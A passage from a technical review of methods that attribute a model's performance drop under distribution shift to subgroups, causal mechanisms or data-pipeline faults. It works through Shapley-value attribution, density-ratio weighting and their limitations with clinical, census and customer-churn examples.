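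In simulations with 8,000 cases from each distribution, Singh and colleagues changed either the labels or the inputs in a way that harmed one subgroup. SHIFT detected the label change in 56% of runs and the input change in 94%. The better of two general tests for distribution shift detected them in 26% and 46%, respectively. Because SHIFT missed the label change in almost half of the runs, a negative result is weak evidence that no subgroup has been harmed.

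Both main case studies start from a visible fall in average accuracy, which makes them easier than one where the average is stable. In one, a network trained to predict public health insurance in Nebraska lost 13.7% accuracy in Louisiana. The label test found a subgroup of about half the target population with a 19.4% loss, and follow-up tests pointed to demographic variables.

Singh and colleagues then updated the model only for this subgroup, using the demographic variables. The c-statistic in Louisiana rose from 0.692 to 0.748, compared with 0.730 after retraining for everyone on all variables, though the confidence intervals of the two updates overlap. In a subgroup that the general retraining had harmed, the targeted model scored 0.664 and the retrained one 0.418. This comparison favours the targeted model, because Singh and colleagues chose the subgroup after seeing that the retrained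 model did poorly there.

The other case study is a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital. It lost 6.1% accuracy when Singh and colleagues moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients. The input test found a subgroup, made up of 42% of the target patients, in which the loss was 15.4%. The leading explanation for both inputs and labels was the recorded number of emergency department visits. They therefore suspected that this variable meant different things at the two hospitals, and they discovered that the hospitals' records had been processed differently. Once they corrected the variable, the input test no longer found a significant loss in any subgroup.

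## Attributing a performance change to causal mechanisms

Splitting a performance change between inputs and labels treats all the inputs as one block. If a hospital starts admitting older patients in the same month that its laboratory changes a blood test, both count as input changes, though the hospital could reverse only the second. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, instead give a separate share of the performance change to each mechanism, meaning the distribution of one variable given its direct causes.

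### From a causal graph to an attribution

Suppose age affects blood pressure, and both affect the risk of death. The causal graph for these variables splits their joint distribution into three mechanisms:

P(age) P(blood pressure | age) P(death | age, blood pressure)

The method then has five steps:

1. Choose a subset of the mechanisms, switch them to their target versions and keep the source versions of the rest. The result is a hybrid distribution, for example one with the target's ages but the source's relation between age and blood pressure.
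2. Estimate the model's average loss under the hybrid by weighting source cases. A case's weight is the product of the density ratios of the switched mechanisms.
3. Subtract the model's loss on the source to get the value of the subset.
4. Repeat this for every subset.
5. Switch the mechanisms one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change in value that each one brings.

The average in step 5 is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here it divides the performance change among the mechanisms. Three mechanisms have eight subsets, and each additional mechanism doubles that number, so Zhang and colleagues use approximations for large graphs.

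For each density ratio, they train two classifiers to tell target cases from source cases. One classifier receives the variable and its causes, and the other receives only the causes. With equal numbers of source and target cases, a variable without causes needs only one classifier. For other variables, the ratio is

(odds of "target" given the variable and its causes) / (odds of "target" given the causes).

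The Shapley values always add up to the total change in loss. The graph also keeps the explanation short. If the target's patients are older and their blood pressure differs only because of their age, age receives the whole attribution.

These results depend on three assumptions:

- The causal graph is correct, and the data include every variable in it.
- The shift consists of independent changes to one or more mechanisms.
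- Any value that a variable can take in the target, given its causes, can also occur in the source.

Like DISDE, the method also needs some labelled target cases and a loss that is an average over cases.

### The same change in loss from different mechanisms

Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show why the method needs a graph. A model predicts Y as φX, and its loss is the squared error. In one process, the label causes the input: Y has mean μ and variance 1, and X is Y plus noise. In the other, the input causes the label: X has mean μ and variance 1, and Y is X plus noise. If the mean of the cause moves from μ₁ to μ₂, the loss changes in both processes by

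(1 − φ)² (μ₂² − μ₁²).

The prediction error equals (1 − φ) times the cause plus a noise term that does not depend on μ. The whole change comes from P(Y) in the first process and from P(X) in the second, but the loss changes by the same amount in both, so we can't identify the mechanism from performance alone.

The change is also zero in two cases where the mean has moved. If φ = 1, the prediction error is only noise, so the loss doesn't depend on how far the mean moves. If μ₂ = −μ₁, the squared means are equal. For example, if φ = 1/2 and the mean goes from −2 to 2, the model's predictions are too high by 1 on average before the shift and too low by 1 afterwards.

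The example holds φ fixed, but training would choose a different φ for each process. With a source mean of 0 and plenty of data, the best slope is 1/2 if the label causes the input and 1 if the input causes the label. Moving the mean to 2 then raises the loss by 1 if the label causes the input, but doesn't change the loss if the input causes the label.

If the causal graph is wrong, the method can attribute this entire rise to the wrong mechanism. When the label causes the input but the developer assumes the reverse, the method attributes the whole rise to P(Y | X), although the only mechanism that changed was P(Y). The full data can help identify the correct graph, because P(X | Y) is the same in source and target while P(Y | X) is not. A developer who expects few mechanisms to change would therefore prefer the correct graph. If every mechanism may have changed, though, both graphs fit the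 data.

### Three meanings of a zero

A mechanism can have a Shapley value of zero for three reasons.

| Reason for the zero | Effect of switching the mechanism | Source and target versions of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| It did not change | Zero in every subset | Identical |
| It changed without affecting this model's performance | Zero in every subset | Different |
| Its effects cancel across subsets | Positive in some subsets, negative in others | Different |

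The shift in the mean with φ = 1 belongs in the second row. As an example of the third row, suppose a model's inputs fall into two regions. Region 1 contains 80% of the source inputs and 50% of the target inputs. A change in the labels also raises the error in region 1 from 10% to 30% and lowers it in region 2 from 30% to 10%.

| Overall error | Source labels | Target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Source inputs | 14% | 26% |
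| Target inputs | 20% | 20% |

Changing the inputs adds 6 points under the source labels and removes 6 under the target labels, so the inputs have a Shapley value of zero. Changing the labels adds 12 points under the source inputs and none under the target inputs, so the labels have a Shapley value of 6 points, which is the entire rise.

The Shapley value alone cannot distinguish these three reasons. The developer can identify the third from the values of the individual subsets, which the method calculates anyway. To separate the first two, the developer has to compare the source and target versions of the mechanism directly. With finite data, sampling error usually gives even an unchanged mechanism a small positive or negative value, which makes all three reasons harder to identify.

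Attribution makes a total change of zero easier to interpret. A mechanism that improves performance gets a negative value, which offsets the positive value of one that harms it. In the earlier example where the error stayed at 14%, the values were +4.8 points for inputs and −4.8 for labels.

Offsetting effects can also hide part of the harm when performance does get worse. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the mean of X and the slope of the relation between X and Y both change. The change in slope raises the squared error by 0.169, but the shift in X lowers it by 0.064, so the net rise is only 0.105.

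### Explaining the shift instead of the performance

*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) developed the approach that Zhang and colleagues build on, but it attributes the change in the distribution rather than the change in performance. It measures this change by the KL divergence from the source to the target, which splits exactly into one term per mechanism. The split doesn't require ordering the mechanisms, and no term can be negative. A term is zero only if its mechanism is the same in both distributions, at least for the values of the causes that occur in the target.

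A mechanism can account for most of this divergence but none of the change in performance. Suppose Y equals a slope times X plus noise, X and the noise both have variance 1, and the model predicts that Y equals X. The mean of X moves from −1 to 1, and the true slope falls from 1 to 0.8.

| | Distribution of X | Relation between X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to KL divergence | 2.00 | 0.04 |
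| Contribution to change in squared error | 0 | +0.08 |

The inputs account for 98% of the shift, but the change in slope causes all of the performance loss. A developer who investigated the largest shift first would start with the wrong mechanism. Unlike the divergence, the effect on performance depends on the model. If this model's slope were 0.9, halfway between the old and new slopes, neither change would affect its loss.

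For a single variable, such as income, the divergence no longer separates into one term per mechanism, so Budhathoki and colleagues use Shapley values too. They studied why more men than women earned over $50,000 in 30,718 US census records from 1994. In their graph, education affects occupation, and both affect income. Nearly all of the difference came from the mechanism for occupation given education, meaning that men and women with the same recorded education had different kinds of jobs. The graph has only three variables, so this mechanism includes the effects of anything left out, such as the subject a person studied.

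They also test whether a mechanism has changed by checking whether a variable still depends on which dataset a case came from once the variable's direct causes are known. This can help separate the first two meanings of a zero, although the test may miss a real change if the sample is small.

### Experiments on known and real shifts

Zhang and colleagues first tested their method on shifts they had created. In one simulation, they both cut the link between the label and one of the model's inputs and changed a spurious correlation. The method attributed the entire drop in accuracy to the spurious correlation, because the model relied on it much more than on that input.

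They also coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour helped predict the label, then changed how strongly the two were related. An ordinary network lost accuracy, and the method attributed the drop to the colour mechanism. They applied the same shift to a network trained to minimise worst-group loss, the approach of Sagawa and colleagues described earlier. This network hardly used colour, so the method attributed almost nothing to the colour mechanism.

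In a third test, Zhang and colleagues used a generative model to produce face images and changed between one and six of the nine mechanisms behind attributes such as age and baldness. They compared the changed mechanisms with those that had the largest attributions. The average score was 100% for one changed mechanism and between 72% and 93% for two to six. If the score is the share of changed mechanisms found, random guessing would average 67% when six of the nine have changed, so the 91% score in that case is only 24 points better than chance. Some of the changes may not have affected the model's performance, so a correct attribution could score below 100%.

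In the most practical test, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from intensive-care records at hospitals in the Midwestern United States, then applied it to hospitals in the South. They had deliberately removed records unevenly by age, leaving too few older patients in the training data. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, rose by 0.0366. The difference in patients' ages accounted for 0.0108 of this increase, or 29.5%.

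Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data improved the score in the South by 10.8% and narrowed the gap between the regions by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the 250 available Southern cases, either alone or combined with the original data. The attribution therefore helped identify a useful remedy, but it did not predict the remedy's effect, because retraining produces a different model.

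Shifts in medical images are harder to check. For tumour detection in tissue images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the accuracy drops to changes in the images rather than to changes in how the labels relate to the images. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to brain scans of 53 patients with multiple sclerosis. The models in this study outline lesions, and the Dice score measures how well their outlines overlap with those drawn by experts.

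| Loss of Dice score, in points (mean ± spread) | Due to the expert's labelling | Due to the scans |
|---|---|---|
| Different expert | 7.4 ± 8.9 | 1.6 ± 7.1 |
| Different imaging centre | 2.6 ± 5.8 | 6.5 ± 9.1 |

On average, the mechanism that each experiment was meant to change received the larger share. But every spread is larger than its mean, so the averages are weak evidence about any single comparison. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that the experts may have labelled different cases, which would explain why the scans received a share when only the expert was supposed to change. With so few patients, estimation error is another possible explanation.

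### Wrong or incomplete graphs

Developers rarely know the full causal graph. Budhathoki and colleagues note that data from one distribution are usually consistent with several graphs, which can give different attributions. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the correct mechanisms with the separate distribution of each variable, the attributions for the coloured digits were no longer meaningful. The relation between colour and label had changed but the overall share of each colour had not, so the method had no correct distribution to attribute the effect to.

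Tests of a causal graph do not always reveal errors in it. In *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) simulated an online shop where price affects page views, and both affect the share of views that lead to a sale. When they ran the causal attribution with a graph that left out the links between these variables, it identified the wrong causes of a change in revenue, and a standard test failed to reject the graph. In another simulation, the graph's arrows pointed the wrong way, and no test of this kind could have detected the error because the graph linked every pair of variables.

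An omitted variable causes a similar problem. As the West Virginia example showed, a change in the distribution of a missing input looks like a change in the relation between the remaining inputs and the label. The method may still show where the model fails, but it attributes the failure to the wrong mechanism.

*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) requires only an ordering of the variables in which every cause comes before its effects, not the full causal graph. The method still assumes that no unobserved variable differs between the two datasets and affects both the explanatory variables and the outcome.

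*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) goes further and requires only that the inputs be divided into baseline variables, such as age and sex, and the rest. It scores each remaining variable by how well a shift in it explains the variation in performance changes across groups of cases, rather than the average change. This prevents some increases and decreases in error from canceling out. In the two-region example, the new labels raise error by 20 points in one region and lower it by 20 in the other, so the average change on the target inputs is zero, but a score based on the variation would still detect the change. The method has to assume a form for each variable's shift, so a high score suggests a possible cause to investigate but doesn't prove it.

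### Extreme weights

The weights can make the loss estimates unreliable even when the graph is correct, because they multiply. If three switched mechanisms each make a case five times as likely, that case counts 125 times. A few such cases can determine the estimated loss for a subset.

Zhang and colleagues measured the resulting error in a simulation where the correct attribution to labels was 0.169. With 1,000 samples, the mean squared error was 0.031, so the typical error was about 0.18, larger than the attribution itself. With 50,000 samples, the typical error fell to about 0.04. The intensive-care study had only 250 target cases, so its attributions may be imprecise.

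Quintas-Martinez and colleagues reduce the dependence on weights by combining them with a regression. Take the model's loss on each case as the outcome, and let g(x) be a regression's prediction of that loss. The average loss with target inputs and source labels is then

E_Q[g(X)] + E_P[w(X)(loss − g(X))].

The second term averages to zero if the regression is correct, whatever the weights are, and it removes the regression's error if the weights are correct. In the two-region example, suppose the regression wrongly predicts 10% error everywhere. The first term is then 10%, and the second term adds 0.5 × 20 = 10 points for region 2, giving the correct 20%.

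The same idea extends to longer chains of mechanisms, where each mechanism needs either a correct regression or correct weights. It also gives confidence intervals in large samples. But it still requires the source and target to overlap.

### Whether averaging over orders has a causal meaning

Under the method's assumptions, the value of each subset of mechanisms is the causal effect on the loss of switching those mechanisms and leaving the others alone. The Shapley value averages several such effects, so it may not match the effect of any real action.

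In the two-region example, the labels have a Shapley value of +6 points, so a developer who used Shapley values to choose a repair would restore the old labels. With the new inputs still in place, the error would stay at 20%. Restoring only the old inputs would raise it to 26%, even though the inputs have a Shapley value of zero.

Zhou and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the 2021 method, object that some of the orders are causally impossible and prefer to follow the causal order. Suppose a shop raises its price from $10 to $12 while demand also grows.

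| Revenue | Old demand | New demand |
|---|---|---|
| Price of $10 | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| Price of $12 | $1,080 | $1,320 |

The Shapley value attributes $100 of the $320 rise to the price and $220 to demand. Zhou and colleagues would change the price first, because price affects the number of units sold, and so would attribute $80 to the price and $240 to demand.

Their objection is only partly convincing. Mechanisms need not change in causal order, and demand could easily have grown before the shop raised its price. If mechanisms can change independently, as both methods assume, every cell of the table is possible. When both mechanisms changed in their simulations, using the causal order gave results closer to the true contributions than the Shapley value did, but they had defined the true contributions by that same order. They acknowledge that there is no single correct answer when the causes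 are independent of one another.

The causal order is useful because it gives the amount the shop would lose now if demand returned to its old level, which is $240. Shapley values are better suited to dividing the total without favouring one order. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) compromises by averaging over only some of the orders, but the attributions then depend on which orders the user permits. The paper reports that its attributions changed when a more detailed graph replaced a coarse one.

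### Faults in the data pipeline

Some of the mechanisms that produce a model's inputs are software. A program may combine tables, fill in missing values or compute averages, and a fault in any of these steps can look like a change in the population. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a causal graph that covers both the software and the outside world. The software part is easier to draw than most causal graphs because a value computed from other values is an effect of them.

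Their example is a company that predicts which customers will leave and offers them promotions. When the data shift, the search has three stages:

1. Find the subsystem where the shift began, such as the data pipeline, the model or the business rules, and alert the team responsible for it.
2. Look inside that subsystem for a cause, such as a failed job or a new software version.
3. If no internal cause explains the shift, check whether an outside change does, such as a service outage.

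The search can also end with "cannot determine" if neither a known fault nor a known outside cause explains the shift. The paper is a proposal with a research agenda and contains no experiments. Its main examples also trace data shifts, which may not affect performance, though Leest and colleagues suggest adding true labels to the map to attribute performance changes.

A developer who has found several faults still needs to know which are worth repairing. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, estimate this without labels from the target distribution. They separate a change in the population from a change in how the pipeline records it. Suppose customers of a music service seem less active. If they really are listening less, more of them will probably leave, but if the software failed to match them to their listening records,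 their activity and their chance of leaving haven't changed.

The table shows the average error in estimating the F1 score of a model that predicts who will leave, under different assumptions about the shift.

| What really changed | Assuming no change | Assuming the population changed | Assuming the recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
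| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When the population and the faults in its data both changed, assuming that only one had changed gave a worse estimate than assuming that neither had. Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both changes on older, labelled data. For example, if the age field is now blank for 60% of customers, they blank it at the same rate in the old data. They then weight the old cases to match the new population, using only variables that the faults have not affected. To estimate the gain from repairing one fault, they run the model on these data with and without it, leaving the other faults in place. This gives the effect of that repair under current conditions, rather than an average over possible orderings of the changes.

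They tested the method on 15 datasets with simulated faults. For the music service with missing data, the average error in the estimated F1 gain was 3.3 points when they assumed repairs have no effect, 2.4 when they reproduced only the fault, and 1.6 when they also matched the new population. Matching the population reduced the average error for every combination of dataset group, fault type and performance measure, though sometimes only slightly.

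In a simulated twelve-week deployment, the size of a fault was a poor guide to how much repairing it would improve performance. In week 6, a failed link to the customer profiles affected many cases, but repairing it would have helped little. In week 9, correcting a currency-unit error offered by far the largest gain, but the estimated gain was slightly negative when the population was not matched. In week 12, replacing outdated activity data would have lowered the F1 score because the drop in recall would have outweighed the rise in precision.

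These tests assumed that the developer had correctly identified the faults and could reproduce them. The weighting also misses changes in the population that do not show up in the unaffected variables. In week 8 of the deployment, performance fell sharply as the share of customers who left nearly doubled, and the method did not detect the fall.
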